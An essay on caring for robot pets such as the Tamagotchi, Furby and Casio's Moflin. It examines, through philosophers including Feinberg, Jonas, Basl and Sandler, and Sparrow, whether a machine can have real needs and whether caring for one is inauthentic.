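# Caring for Robots, Dolls and Pets: Whether a Robot's Needs Are Real and Whether It Matters

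## Dolls, pets and robots that ask for care

A social robot is one that its makers intend people to treat as a social partner. The most familiar kind is the robot pet, a small, often furry machine that chirps, wriggles or whines until somebody strokes or feeds it. Toy companies have sold robot pets since the late 1990s, and electronics firms now sell them to adults. Owners look after them, carry them to work and sometimes grieve when they break. People disagree about whether looking after a machine does its owner any good, whether the machine needs anything, and, if it doesn't, whether there is something wrong with caring for it.

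### Four objects

A plush toy, a Tamagotchi, a Casio Moflin and a dog are enough to show where the difficulty lies.

A plush toy doesn't move or make a sound, and it is hungry only when a child decides it is. If it is left in a cupboard for ten years, it just gathers dust. *The AI experts behind this adorable robot* (Banino, 2026) points out that people still grow attached to teddy bears and even to robot vacuum cleaners, which some owners name, decorate and mourn.

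A Tamagotchi is a plastic egg with three buttons and a small screen showing an animated creature that the owner has to keep alive. Bandai, the manufacturer, described the routine in its original leaflet, reproduced in Manuals.plus' *Tamagotchi Instructions*. The creature hatches after about five minutes and the device beeps. The owner then checks two rows of four hearts, one for hunger and one for happiness, and fills them by serving meals and playing a guessing game. The owner also cleans up droppings, turns off the light at bedtime, and gives injections when a skull appears. Good care lengthens the creature's life. In the English leaflet it eventually returns to its "home planet", and the owner can hatch another egg. AFP (2026) states plainly that Tamagotchi pets can die of neglect. Bandai's press release *1996年に誕生したヘンテコで愛らしい生き物「たまごっち」* (2025) lists the inclusion of "death" among the reasons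 people give for the toy's success.

The first Tamagotchi has few parts. Hackaday's *tamagotchis everywhere* (2021) lists an Epson microcontroller, a 32-by-16-pixel screen with eight icons, buttons and a buzzer. The creature's hunger is a count of hearts that the program lowers over time. We can call its beep a displayed need, meaning behaviour that signals a need whether or not one exists. Bandai built a version of the distinction between displayed and real needs into the game. Its leaflet advises owners to scold the creature if it beeps while its hearts are full. Owners therefore have to learn to tell genuine calls from false ones, even though the same few lines of code produce both.

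Moflin is a furry robot about the size of a guinea pig, made by the Japanese electronics firm Casio. It can do little more than turn and tilt its head and squeak. According to Casio, patting, hugging or speaking to it brings on positive emotions, while neglecting or startling it brings on negative ones. An "emotion map" on the firm's website includes happy, calm, grumpy, anxious and lonely. At worst, a neglected Moflin becomes listless. Erina Ichikawa, who conceived the product, says in Nippon.com's *Adorable, Approachable Androids?* (2026) that a robot which simply sought attention would be tiresome, so Moflin "can resolve its moods alone".

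Moflin also needs charging, in the sense in which a car needs oil. The battery lasts about five hours, and when it runs low the robot stops moving until someone puts it back in its charging bed, as Casio's *My Moflin doesn't move. Why?* explains. Charging cannot make up for a day without attention, or attention for a missed charge. Casio blurs this distinction a little by calling the charger a bed. An owner who doesn't want to provide either can turn Moflin off with a button inside the zip. It then needs only a charge every three to six months to protect the battery, according to Casio's *MofLife App & AI*.

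Under its fur, Moflin has touch, light and motion sensors, a microphone, and software that tracks a simulated mood. The software recognises who is speaking but not what they say. If the owner praises a gesture, Moflin performs a similar one next time; if not, it tries something else. Over about fifty days its expressions become more varied and settle into a "personality", such as shy or affectionate. Casio advertises this as "emotions like a living creature". On the same web page, in answer to a customer's question, Casio states that Moflin has no actual emotions of the kind humans have and that AI simulates the expressions.

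A dog needs more, including food, water, walks, company, a vet, and someone to clean up after it. China Daily's *AI pet mkt cat's meow for the lonely* (2026) puts average spending in urban China last year at 3,006 yuan per dog, or roughly $450. A dog without food grows thin, falls ill and dies, and it cannot be restarted like a Tamagotchi. It also suffers before it dies, because its brain and nervous system allow it to feel hunger and pain. The capacity to have experiences that feel good or bad is usually called sentience. Few people now doubt that dogs are sentient, but Casio does not claim that Moflin is.

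Sentience matters here because most philosophers accept that a sentient being is a moral patient, which means that others can wrong it in its own right. Someone who starves a dog wrongs the dog, whoever owns it, while someone who burns a child's teddy bear wrongs the child, not the bear. Philosophers agree less about whether anything without sentience could be a moral patient, and a good part of the argument about robots depends on the answer.

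### Thirty years of machines to look after

Bandai launched the Tamagotchi in Japan on 23 November 1996, and counts 40 million sold in the first two and a half years. One design decision did much to make the toy demanding. In Bandai Namco's *Join Us in Celebrating Tamagotchi's 30th Anniversary*, Taro Tsuji, the executive in charge of the brand, says that the device has no on/off switch, which discourages owners from leaving their pets alone. (The rule has softened since: a tips page on the official Tamagotchi site offers busy owners a pause function.)

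Furby, a furry, owl-like robot with a moving mouth, followed in 1998. Tiger Electronics (1999) wrote the toy's manual in the first person, with a section on how to work out "what I need". A hungry Furby said so in its own invented language and opened its mouth, and the child fed it by pressing a fingertip on its tongue, six to ten times for a full meal. If it wasn't fed, it said it was unwell and stopped responding to anything except feeding. Recovery took ten to fifteen feeds and then some play. All of the food was pretend, and the manual warns children not to offer real food. A Furby that behaved erratically, however, needed four new AA batteries. A Furby could not die, and one that nobody played with took a nap. *Like Furbies with AI*, from the technology site Notebookcheck, gives sales of over 40 million in three years, but this is not the maker's own figure.

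Sony's robot dog AIBO went on sale in 1999 and cost too much for most children. In 2002 the philosopher Robert Sparrow argued that affection for such robots rests on a mistake about what they are. In 2000 the robotics company iRobot and the toymaker Hasbro released My Real Baby, a robotic baby doll that had a moving face and made its own demands. PARO, a robotic baby seal that responds to stroking, grew out of work at a Japanese public research institute. Care homes use it with people with dementia, who may not be sure what it is.

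GROOVE X released Lovot, a wheeled, big-eyed robot that does no chores, in Japan in 2019. It rolls up to people and lifts its arms, which owners read as a request for a hug. On the LOVOT website, the company describes a robot that "stirs your instinct to love" and that, like people, "seeks gentleness and reassurance". The current version, Lovot 3.0, has a processor capable of up to 100 trillion operations a second, which it uses to remember the faces of family members and respond to their gestures. That is far more computing power than a Tamagotchi has, but it may not bring Lovot any closer to having a real need. GROOVE X opens its corporate page with the words "It isn't alive," though it also runs what it calls a robot hospital.

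Ichikawa began work on Moflin in 2012 and had a prototype in 2017, but Casio hesitated. A crowdfunding campaign in 2020 raised thirty times its target, and the robot went on sale in Japan in November 2024 for 59,400 yen, thirty times the price of the first Tamagotchi.

### The market in 2025 and 2026

Tamagotchi is still by far the most widely sold product of this kind. Bandai announced in August 2025 that total shipments had passed 100 million, about half of them outside Japan. The company admits that the end of the first boom left it with a large unsold stock, so the number sold is somewhat lower. The latest model, Tamagotchi Paradise, came out in July 2025.

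Moflin sells on a much smaller scale. Mynavi News' *カシオ「Moflin」に癒やしカラー「さくら色」が登場* (2026) reports that more than 10,000 were sold in about the first seven months, and that total sales since the Japanese launch had reached 20,000 by December 2025, which Casio says was better than it expected. Moflin had been available in the United States and Britain only since October. Casio had single women of around forty in mind, and most owners are women, but they range from their twenties to their fifties. The Straits Times' *Casio to expand sales of popular AI pet robot Moflin* (2026) reports a Chinese launch in June 2026. A pink version followed in Japan in September and, according to Casio America's *Comfort now comes in pink* (2026), in the United States in October.

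Sony, by contrast, plans to stop selling its robot dog, aibo, in Japan. Kyodo News' *Sony to end sales of aibo dog robot in Japan* (2026) reports that the company announced in July 2026 that sales there would end once stocks ran out, but that it would continue repairs in Japan and sales in the United States. Sony revived the robot dog as aibo in 2018 and has never disclosed how many it has sold.

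Many new companion robots have appeared recently. Nubia, a Chinese phone maker, launched the iMoochi in July 2026; it yawns and simulates hunger. Sweekar, which the company Takway showed at the CES trade fair in January, is more like a Tamagotchi with a body. BGR's *4 Robot Companions That High-Tech Pet Lovers Need To See* explains that owners must feed it and give it attention to keep it "alive", at least until it reaches adulthood and can look after itself. Mirumi, from the Tokyo firm Yukai Engineering, is a fluffy robot that clips to a bag and looks around when it hears a noise. The first 3,000 in Japan sold out within a week of its launch in April 2026. But Mirumi displays few needs, which is a reason to be careful with figures for "AI pets" as a whole, because they include many machines that display few or no needs.

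The forecasts deserve the same caution. One research firm expects the pet robot market to grow by 6 per cent a year until 2033. Another, in The Straits Times' *Japan's entertainment robots diversify with AI, offer comfort* (2026), expects sales to more than double between 2025 and 2032, which would require growth of at least 10 per cent a year. The two firms may well be measuring different things.

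Wang Yimeng, a 29-year-old in Shanghai who works long hours and whose landlord forbids animals, bought a robot called Ropet because, she told China Daily, "It won't die, get sick or shed." She looks after the robot and takes it on business trips, but she likes that it makes none of the demands a dog inevitably would.

### Caring about, caring for and being cared for

Caring about something is an attitude: what happens to it matters to you. Caring for something, in the sense used here, is an activity, such as feeding it, cleaning it or calming it down. The two often go together, but a man can care about a dog that now lives with his former wife and never feed it again. A kennel worker can care for forty dogs, and do it well, without feeling much about any of them. The same is true of machines. A mother who keeps her daughter's Tamagotchi going during school hours is caring for it, though she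 may care only about her daughter. And someone who has left a Moflin switched off on a shelf for a year may still hate to lose it.

Some new robots are supposed to care for their owners instead of being cared for. The makers of the Familiar, a furry robot due in 2027, told Banino that it will nuzzle a person who seems stressed and try to coax one who has sat still for too long off the sofa. Sharp's *“おれさま”なポケとも第２弾登場！* (2026) presents the second version of Poketomo, a palm-sized robot that chats with its owner and keeps them company. Such robots raise other questions, but not whether a robot's needs are real, because the needs they are meant to meet are human. That question arises only when a person cares for a robot. Moflin is slightly harder to classify because Casio sells it as a comfort to its owner, though much of that comfort comes from comforting Moflin.

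According to the authenticity objection, this kind of care is defective because caring for something means meeting its needs, and a robot has no real needs, since it isn't alive.

One reply is that people have long fed dolls, dressed them and put them to bed, even though dolls need nothing either. If that isn't wrong, a robot's lack of real needs isn't enough to make caring for it wrong.

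## Whether only living things can have needs

Nobody who raises the authenticity objection denies that a Moflin with a flat battery needs charging. The objection must therefore rest on a stricter sense of "need", in which a hungry dog needs food but a Moflin needs nothing. Philosophers have tried for decades to define that sense, thinking mostly of people, then of animals and plants, and only occasionally of machines.

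### Needing oil and needing food

An instrumental need is something a person or thing requires for a purpose. A full statement of the need includes the purpose, as in "a car needs oil to run" or "a burglar needs a crowbar to get in". The statement can be true even if the purpose is worthless.

An absolute need is something a being must have to avoid being harmed. Feinberg (1974), in *The Rights of Animals and Unborn Generations*, makes a similar distinction. He writes that in one sense a thing needs whatever it requires to reach a goal or perform a function, and in the other it needs whatever is good for it and would be harmed without. A car needs petrol only in the first, instrumental sense. Running out may inconvenience someone, but it does not harm the car.

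McLeod (2014), in *Absolute Biological Needs*, defines absolute needs as those that do not depend on the ends, goals or purposes of personal agents. A stray dog needs water even if nobody wants to keep it alive. McLeod reports that the best-known defenders of absolute needs, the philosophers David Wiggins and Garrett Thomson, argued from language that the verb "need" has both an absolute sense and one that depends on such ends. For Wiggins, a being needs something absolutely if, as things stand, it cannot avoid harm without that thing.

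Wiggins also separated needing from wanting. A man can want a bottle because it is a good Burgundy if he merely believes that it is, but a diabetic can need an injection because it is insulin only if it really is insulin. What someone needs depends on how the world is and not just on what anyone thinks, so people can be mistaken about needs, including their own. A child who is sure that her Furby needs feeding may therefore be wrong.

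In *To Have a Need*, Colton finds Wiggins's harm test inadequate and adds that people also need things that merely reduce danger. A motorist needs a seat belt, for example, though almost every journey ends safely without the belt doing anything. Colton proposes that one needs something when the quality of one's life, or its expected quality, depends on having it. This definition handles seat belts better than the harm test does, but it doesn't change the position of robots, because it would apply to a robot only if the robot had a life that could go better or worse.

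Other philosophers hold that all needs are instrumental, and that the dog needs water only in order to live. Even if they are right, the dog differs from the car, because the dog is trying to stay alive and the car isn't trying to do anything. Defenders of absolute needs answer that some beings without purposes, such as plants, can still be harmed. But philosophers disagree about whether plants can be harmed, and Feinberg thinks they can't.

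Anscombe's *Modern Moral Philosophy* (1958) makes the line between machines and organisms look less sharp. She says that machinery needs oil because "running without oil is bad for it", or because it runs badly without oil. Similarly, to say that a plant needs a certain environment is to say that it won't flourish otherwise, not that you want it to have that environment. What people want affects whether they water the plant, but not whether it needs water. Anscombe was arguing against the idea, which she traces to David Hume, that no statement about needs can follow from plain facts. She thinks the inference is not even doubtful for plants. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Needs in Moral and Political Philosophy* describes scepticism about the objectivity of needs as one of the main objections to giving them moral weight, and Anscombe's plant example is a good answer to it.

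She applied the words "bad for it" to both organisms and machines, and was not trying to separate the two. Still, her examples use different standards. Whether an engine runs well depends on what people want from engines, while the standard for a plant's flourishing seems not to be set by people. If that contrast is sound, it provides the distinction between organisms and machines that the authenticity objection requires.

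### The argument from life

Set out in full, the reasoning behind the objection looks like this:

1. Anything that has an absolute need has a good of its own.
2. Only living things have a good of their own.
3. Robots are not living things.
4. Therefore robots have no absolute needs.

A being has a good of its own if it can fare well or badly in a way that does not depend on anyone else's purposes. The opening premise follows almost directly from the definitions, because going without something can harm a being only if that being can fare well or badly.

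The claim that robots are not living things is true of every robot pet mentioned so far, and GROOVE X says this about Lovot on its website. A xenobot, a tiny machine that researchers assemble from living frog cells, may well be both a robot and alive. The argument would still apply to a Furby, though not to a xenobot kept as a pet.

That leaves the claim that only living things have a good of their own. *Consider the Xenobot* describes it as close to common ground in environmental ethics. On this view, technological artefacts are not alive, have no interests and are mere things. The claim makes life necessary but not sufficient for having a good, so someone can accept it and still doubt that bacteria, for instance, have one. To refute it, a critic has to find a nonliving thing that has a good of its own, or show that there could be one. Its defenders need to explain why being alive should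 make the difference.

### Metabolism as a reason to care

Hans Jonas, a German-born philosopher who developed his theory of life in the 1960s, gave the most ambitious explanation. He began with metabolism, the constant exchange of matter between an organism and its surroundings. A stone lasts because its matter stays in place, whereas a dog keeps replacing much of its matter as it turns food into muscle and blood and later loses them. EBSCO's *Mortality and Morality by Hans Jonas*, a summary of a collection of his essays, describes the material parts as "only temporary contents" of the organism.

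Jonas concluded from this that an organism persists as an activity, since its matter comes and goes, and that it exists only as long as it keeps that activity up. It is free of any particular atoms but always requires new ones, and he thought need first arises from this combination of freedom and dependence. An organism also works constantly to stay alive. Jonas took this to show that all organisms, plants as well as people, have an interest in their own existence, and even a concern for it.

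Food becomes part of a dog's body, whereas petrol passes through an engine without becoming part of it. A car that runs out of petrol is still a complete car, but a dog without food dies and no longer exists. Moflin is like the car. Its owner can switch it off, leave it in a drawer for a couple of months and switch the same machine on again, and it is hard to say that anything went badly for it in the meantime.

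This account supports the authenticity objection better than the bare statement that robots aren't alive, but it has trouble explaining dormancy. Some bacterial spores and dried seeds go for years with hardly any measurable metabolism and then become active again, rather like the Moflin in the drawer. A follower of Jonas can answer that dormancy is one way organisms keep themselves in existence. That may be true, but then an organism doesn't have to work for its existence at every moment.

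The word "concern" causes more serious trouble. Wandschneider (2025), who also treats self-maintenance as a central problem about organisms, describes it as constant concern for one's own existence and concedes that this is anthropomorphic. If "concern" is figurative, it means only that a bacterium's chemistry tends to keep the bacterium alive, which doesn't explain why staying alive would be good for it. If it is literal, the bacterium minds what happens to it, which few people believe.

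Jonas leaned towards the literal reading. He argued that we are entitled to trace some kind of inner life back to the beginning of life, because human minds developed from earlier life without a break and each of us knows one living thing, ourselves, from the inside. But continuity doesn't show when a trait began. Skeletons also developed from earlier life without a break, even though the first cells had no bones.

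### What nectar is for

Many philosophers who want to say that plants and microbes have a good of their own prefer to do so without attributing an inner life to them. They are usually biocentrists, who think every living thing deserves moral consideration for its own sake. Moosavi sets out their standard reasoning in *The Function Argument for Ascribing Interests*. An organism maintains and reproduces itself using parts that have functions. The function of a tree's roots is to absorb water and nutrients. Watering the tree is good for it because water allows the roots, and everything that depends on them, to perform their functions.

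Before Darwin, people could explain the function of roots by appealing to a designer. The usual modern explanation is natural selection. Flowers make nectar, which attracts insects that spread pollen. Plants that made nectar left more descendants for that reason, so today's flowers have nectar because of what it did for their ancestors. On this account, nectar is literally there to attract pollinators. Philosophers call the account etiological because it bases a part's function on the causes that produced the part.

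Basl and Sandler build on this in *The good of non-sentient entities*. They argue that selection gave the parts of an organism their ends, and that an organism whose parts have ends is itself a goal-directed system, with survival and reproduction among its goals. On their view, such a system has a good of its own, in that whatever helps it reach its goals is good for it and whatever hinders it is bad for it. Acid rain, for example, is bad for a sugar maple whether or not anyone has ever seen a sugar maple.

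They also distinguish having an interest from taking an interest. A maple can't take an interest in anything, because that requires awareness. But a newborn baby takes no interest in vaccination either, and vaccination is still in the baby's interest. The baby can feel ill and the maple can't, so the comparison shows only that the two ideas are different. They appeal to the history of selection to show that the maple has interests at all.

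On this account, a flower that formed by pure chance would have no good of its own, even if it were molecularly identical to a natural one, because it would have no history. Basl and Sandler accept this odd result because they know of no other account that explains why sunlight is good for a maple without appealing to somebody's wishes or merely asserting it.

### The wheelbarrow

The next difficulty concerns robots directly, although Basl and Sandler came to it through synthetic biology, in which scientists design and build organisms. People put lids on thermoses because lids keep drinks hot. If selecting a part for its effect gives it an end, then the lid has an end. If parts with ends make a goal-directed system, then the thermos is one. And if a goal-directed system has a good of its own, then so does the thermos, and no step in this argument requires it to be alive.

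Anyone who holds that the maple has needs but the thermos does not has to find a relevant difference between them. Biocentrists can't just point out that the maple is alive, because they explain why life matters by saying that living things are goal-directed, and the thermos is goal-directed too.

Perhaps organisms have needs because they actively respond to disturbances, repair themselves and keep their internal conditions steady. Some artefacts do these things too. Basl and Sandler mention the computer fan that speeds up as the processor gets hot, and the software that finds and isolates infected files. The maple would still differ from the computer in having a metabolism, but without an account such as Jonas's of why metabolism matters, pointing this out only restates that the maple is alive.

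A natural origin doesn't seem to be the relevant difference either. Suppose scientists design a bacterium with only the genes it needs to survive, repair itself and reproduce. If they stop feeding it, that seems as bad for it as it would be for any other bacterium. Moosavi adds that populations of clay crystals may meet the conditions for natural selection, yet nobody supposes that crystals have interests.

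One reply is that a machine's goals come from people. The environmental philosopher Paul Taylor wrote that the goals of machines are derivative, while those of living things are original. Basl and Sandler see two things that this could mean, both of which are also true of some living things. The first is that no one can explain the machine's goals without mentioning other people's intentions. The same would be true of a child whose parents used genetics and upbringing to make her want to be a musician, but the ambition would still be hers. The second is that machines exist for others to use. So do dogs from breeds that people developed to catch rats, but breaking such a dog's leg still harms the dog, besides making it less useful for catching rats.

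The musician is not a good model for the thermos. Her desires make the ambition hers, but the thermos has no desires, and nothing else makes keeping the tea hot its goal rather than the picnicker's. Moosavi makes the related point that having an end does not by itself show that reaching it is good for the thing that has it. Eyes are for seeing, but the person benefits from seeing, not the eyes. An exercise routine may have the purpose of making someone fitter, but the routine gets nothing out of it. Moosavi also borrows an example from the philosopher Mark Bedau, in which a stick floating down a river is pinned against a rock by the backwash that the stick itself creates. The stick stays there because of an effect it has, but no one thinks it is better off as a result.

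Basl and Sandler, by contrast, accept that artefacts have a good of their own. They point out that people say going without oil is bad for a car, and that they may mean it literally. Even if humanity died out, rusting would still be bad for the cars left behind. They also make this conclusion easier to accept by insisting that a thing can have a good without anyone having to take account of it.

Basl later used this to argue against biocentrism. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *The Death of the Ethic of Life*, a review of his 2019 book, describes the dilemma. Biocentrists who reject the selection account lose what Basl thinks is the only available basis for the welfare of plants. If they keep it and still treat such welfare as a source of moral status, they must grant that status to many things that no one wants to include. Basl concludes that interests of this kind generally don't matter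 morally, whether they belong to oaks or ovens. Moosavi replies that Basl doesn't convincingly explain why they don't matter. An easier explanation of why nobody owes anything to an oven is that ovens have no interests.

If Basl and Sandler are right, however, nonliving things can also have a good of their own, and Moflin has one. Casio chose Moflin's parts so that the robot would comfort its owner. Charging it would therefore be good for it, and stroking it probably would be too, since its squeaks are meant to get people to stroke it. More strangely, a Tamagotchi that dies of neglect would have worked as it should, because Bandai intended it to die if its owner neglected it. A teddy bear would also have a good, which hugging promotes. On this view, Moflin's need for its owner is closer to a tool's need for something to work on than to a dog's need for its owner.

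The philosopher Sune Holm favours an organisational account, which also excludes wheelbarrows. On this account, a part has a function if it helps to maintain the system that maintains the part. A heart pumps the blood that keeps the body alive, and the body keeps the heart alive. A wheelbarrow's handles do nothing to preserve the wheelbarrow. The account admits synthetic bacteria and excludes ordinary tools, which Holm counts in its favour. Basl answers him in *Nothing Good Will Come from Giving up on Aetiological Accounts of Teleology* and defends the selection account. He regards the supposed gulf between artefacts and organisms as "a central dogma of environmental ethics" that synthetic organisms force us to reconsider.

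Moosavi isn't satisfied with either account. She notes that critics of the organisational account have pointed out that flames and hurricanes maintain themselves too. More fundamentally, she thinks that neither a history of selection nor a causal loop can show by itself that anything is good for anyone. She prefers to say that calling something an organism's function is already an evaluative claim, which no description of causes can replace. That view may exclude artefacts, but she admits that an argument of this kind has limits.

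### Feinberg on mere things

Feinberg argues that "a mere thing, however valuable to others, has no good of its own," because interests are made out of wishes, drives and aims, and a mere thing has none. People certainly ought to look after the Taj Mahal, for example, but its custodians keep it in repair for the sake of a nation's pride and of people who love art, not for its own sake.

He admits that plants are a harder case. They are not mere things, because they grow according to a nature of their own. But he argues that interests are made up of desires and aims, which require something like belief. A creature that wants one thing as a means to another must at least expect the first to lead to the second. Trees expect nothing, so he concludes that they have no interests. On his view, an oak needs water to grow just as a car needs oil to run, and a drought harms no one unless someone cares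 about the oak.

Feinberg argues that when people say a plant is flourishing, it is really the gardener's interest in the plant that flourishes. His example is a gardener who pinches the dead flowers off a bush before they can set seed, so that it will produce more flowers. People say the bush is flourishing, even though the gardener has frustrated its own tendency. The example shows only that people sometimes use the word loosely. Feinberg concedes in a footnote that people also say weeds flourish, which he puts down to irony or metaphor, whereas Anscombe can take that remark at face value.

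His own account is also somewhat loose. When he first lists what interests are made of, he includes latent tendencies, direction of growth and natural fulfilments, all of which an oak has. He introduces the requirement of belief only when he gets to plants.

Feinberg distinguishes the two senses of "need" by looking at where we direct our sympathy or reproach. If John Doe's walls need painting, we direct it at John Doe. If a child needs a good meal, we sympathize with the child. When a robot whimpers, people tend to sympathize with the robot. Feinberg would say that anyone who does so has stopped thinking of the robot as a mere thing. Their sympathy doesn't prove that the robot has a need, and whether the whimper deceives them is a separate question.

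Moosavi places Feinberg among the sentientists, who hold that only sentient beings have interests. But Feinberg's argument relies more on belief and desire than on feeling, although he does mention that trees know neither pleasure nor pain. The difference hardly matters for animals, because these capacities usually occur together, but in machines they might not. A robot vacuum cleaner that maps a flat and plans a route to the uncleaned rooms has something a little like an aim and an expectation, though nobody thinks it feels pleasure. Feinberg partly answers this by imagining a creature that comes into existence already "wound up" to pursue some goal, without any reason of its own. He denies that its propensity is a desire. His description fits the vacuum cleaner rather well, but it might not fit a machine that revised its own goals based on what it learned.

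Sentience is a firmer criterion for having needs. When a dog is in pain, things are going badly for the dog because the experience itself is bad, and we can know this without asking what a designer intended or how dogs evolved. A thermos, or a vacuum cleaner stuck under a sofa, has no such experience. But this criterion also implies that drought is bad for an oak only in the way that rust is bad for a gate, which many people find hard to accept.

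### Five cases

The table shows what kind of need each example has under different views of what gives a thing a good of its own.

| | If metabolism does | If functions produced by selection do | If sentience does |
|---|---|---|---|
| An oak without water | Absolute | Absolute | Instrumental |
| A bacterium without nutrients | Absolute | Absolute | Instrumental |
| A car without oil | Instrumental | Absolute | Instrumental |
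| A robot pet with a low battery | Instrumental | Absolute | Instrumental |
| A sentient machine, if there were one | Instrumental | Absolute | Absolute, for whatever it would suffer without |

People who tie absolute needs to life attribute them to the oak and the bacterium but not to the sentient machine, while people who tie them to sentience do the opposite. Both groups deny that the robot with the low battery has such needs, so the authenticity objection can be right about Moflin whether or not plants have them. Only the selection account gives Moflin an absolute need, and it does so on grounds that also give one to the car.

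The best test of whether life itself matters is to imagine a machine that has no metabolism but is in agony, which a change of temperature would end. It would be absurd to deny that the machine needed the change just because it wasn't alive. Someone who thinks that only living things have needs can reply that such a machine is impossible, because only living things can feel. That may be true, but then life would only make it possible for a being to have feelings, and would not itself be what makes something matter to that being.

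A sentient machine would not automatically need electricity. If it dreaded a low battery, it would need to be charged, or at least to be rid of the dread. If running down were like falling into dreamless sleep, and someone was sure to plug it in the next morning, it might need charging no more than a Moflin does.

### Robots that keep themselves going

Thermostats already regulate the temperature of a room, and some robot vacuum cleaners return to their docks when their batteries run low. A more ambitious idea is to give a robot an easily damaged body and the task of keeping its internal states within the limits that body needs to keep working. Animals do this with their temperature and blood sugar, and biologists call it homeostasis. Such a robot would have to respond to its surroundings according to how they were affecting it.

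Today's robot pets lack this. A Furby could complain of hunger with fresh batteries, and Moflin's simulated mood can sink while its battery is full. In both toys, the displayed need is unrelated to what keeps the machine running. In a self-regulating robot the two would coincide, and if it whined when its battery was low, the whine would at least be an accurate sign of its condition.

If a robot could monitor its own wear and repair the damage, that would make a large difference to anyone who bases an organism's good on self-maintenance. Moosavi quotes the philosopher Kenneth Goodpaster on plants' "obvious tendencies to maintain and heal themselves", and Jay Kantor on their homeostatic functions. The robot would have tendencies of the same general kind, so biocentrists who admit plants for this reason would have to admit the robot as well or find a better reason.

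Jonas would reply that the robot keeps its temperature steady but doesn't make its own body, which is the same lump of metal and silicone throughout and would still be there if the regulating stopped. This reply would be weaker if a robot could routinely build new parts out of raw materials and discard the old ones. That would be very like metabolism, and it would no longer be obvious that robots aren't living things.

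A sentientist would not accept that self-regulation is enough to give a robot needs, because a system can track a quantity without feeling anything about it. The fan in Basl and Sandler's computer responds to heat, but the computer isn't uncomfortable. Feelings such as hunger and pain may have first arisen in animals as a way of registering the state of the body. If so, a robot with a vulnerable body to look after might be a better candidate for feeling than a program that only plays chess. That would be a reason to look more closely at the robot, but not yet evidence that it feels anything.

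### If a machine might be sentient

There is no generally accepted account of how feeling arises. Wandschneider lists the beginning of psychic activity in nature among the old philosophical problems that now seem solvable because of science, but it remains unsolved. One broad view is that feeling depends on how a system is organised, so silicon organised in the right way would produce feeling just as a brain does. Another is that feeling depends on being a living body. Supporters of the second view can still say that only living things have absolute needs, but they now need an argument about consciousness, not just about metabolism or plants.

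Evidence that a robot has feelings is also hard to find. We think that dogs feel pain partly because of how they behave, but also because they have brains and nervous systems like ours and share our ancestry. A robot pet has only the behaviour, which its designers added so that people would respond to it. This fully explains Moflin's squeak without assuming that Moflin has feelings. Speech is no better as evidence, since a system that has learned from human conversation can say that it is lonely whether or not it is.

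The manufacturer's word doesn't always settle the matter either. Casio says that Moflin has no actual emotions of the human kind, and there is no reason to doubt it. The first Tamagotchi was so simple that there was very little about it anyone could have misunderstood. But the makers of a much more complicated machine might make the same claim as Casio and be wrong, because they might not understand everything they had built.

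Uncertainty about whether some future machine could suffer is no reason to think that a Tamagotchi or any robot now on sale has real needs. But it does weaken the reason given for the authenticity objection, which is that a robot needs nothing because it isn't alive. That reason would rule out needs in every non-living machine, including future ones. A better reason is that the robot feels nothing, which further evidence could overturn for a particular machine.

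If well-informed people disagreed about whether a machine had needs, the objection would have to be much weaker. Critics could say that the carer may be responding to a need that isn't there, but not that she has misunderstood what she is dealing with. Similarly, a woman who puts out food every night for a stray cat may be wrong to think it is still around without being confused about cats.

She could still get the machine's needs wrong, even if it turned out to be sentient. Its makers might have programmed it to whimper for strokes that did nothing for it, and given it no way to show that it minded the heat.

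## What is inauthentic about a robot's need

Even if a robot pet feels nothing and needs only charging, someone who raises the authenticity objection still has to explain what is wrong with looking after it. "Inauthentic" might describe the need, the carer's feelings, or the relationship between carer and robot, and a fault in one isn't automatically a fault in the others.

*How to feel about emotionalized artificial intelligence* (Weber-Guskar, 2021) describes Karen, a character inspired by the robot researcher Kate Darling. Karen would like a pet but doesn't want to confine an animal to a small city flat, so she buys a robot dinosaur and calls it Pleo. She "feeds" it with electricity, plays with it and tells her friends about the funny things it does. When a visiting child teases Pleo, she is annoyed. When the child breaks it by accident, she is upset and then very sad. The child's mother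 offers to buy her a new one, but Karen doesn't want one.

Pleo didn't need the child to leave it alone, at least not in the way a dog would, but Karen's annoyance and sadness were real. A feeling is fake if someone only pretends to have it, as Karen might if she put on a sad face to teach the child a lesson. She wasn't pretending, so her feelings aren't fake just because Pleo's needs are unreal.

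A feeling can be real but unwarranted, like a man's terror of a harmless spider. Critics who call feelings like Karen's inauthentic usually mean that a robot doesn't merit them. A relationship, however, is inauthentic when it is mistaken for something it isn't, as when a lonely man believes a paid visitor is his friend.

Weber-Guskar stipulates that no salesperson has misled Karen and that she understands the basics of how Pleo works. The case is harder for the critics if she also repairs such robots for a living, can point to the sensor and the lines of code behind every whimper, and is still moved. Then either something is wrong in her case too, or the objection applies only to confused owners.

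### Sparrow on robot dogs

The best-known version of the objection comes from Sparrow (2002), in *The March of the Robot Dogs*. Sony was then advertising AIBO as "a true companion with real emotions and instincts", and some researchers were proposing robot pets as company for lonely old people. Sparrow suspected that most of the 90,000 or so buyers thought they were getting a cool toy. He objected to the idea that it could be a companion, and his argument runs roughly as follows:

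1. Robot pets don't feel or experience anything.
2. The most important benefits of a pet depend on its having experiences, so people can seem to get them from a robot only by mistaking it, consciously or unconsciously, for a real animal.
3. People who do this are deluding themselves and indulging in sentimentality.
4. We have a duty to ourselves, though a weak one, to see the world accurately.
5. Therefore it is wrong to make robot pets with the intention, or the foreseeable result, that people will delude themselves in this way.

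Few of Sparrow's critics dispute his claim that today's robots feel nothing. He limits it to the foreseeable future, and adds that if someone built a robot with a real personality, there would presumably be nothing wrong with befriending it.

Sparrow concedes that stroking a warm, furry robot might relax people as stroking a cat does, and that a robot pet could give neighbours something to talk about. But he denies that it can be a companion. You can share a walk with a dog only if the dog experiences the walk too. Sparrow considers the objection that none of this matters if the owner feels just as happy. He answers that we value such feelings because we value the relationships they come from, and that the value of a relationship depends on its object. His example is romantic love for an animal, which we don't think makes the lover better off, however intense the experience is.

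The charge of sentimentality rests on the same idea. Sentimentality, in the ordinary sense, means indulging in tender feeling without much regard for whether its object deserves it. Sparrow thinks the only feelings appropriate to a robot are those appropriate to a car, a wristwatch or an antique settee. He allows that parents who had brought up their children alongside a robot might mourn it when it broke, but they would be mourning something that brought back memories, as a cheap watch can.

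This concession explains part of what Karen feels. Turning down a replacement needn't be a sign of confusion, since a widow wouldn't accept an identical new wedding ring either. But the concession doesn't explain her annoyance at the teasing, which looks like annoyance on Pleo's behalf.

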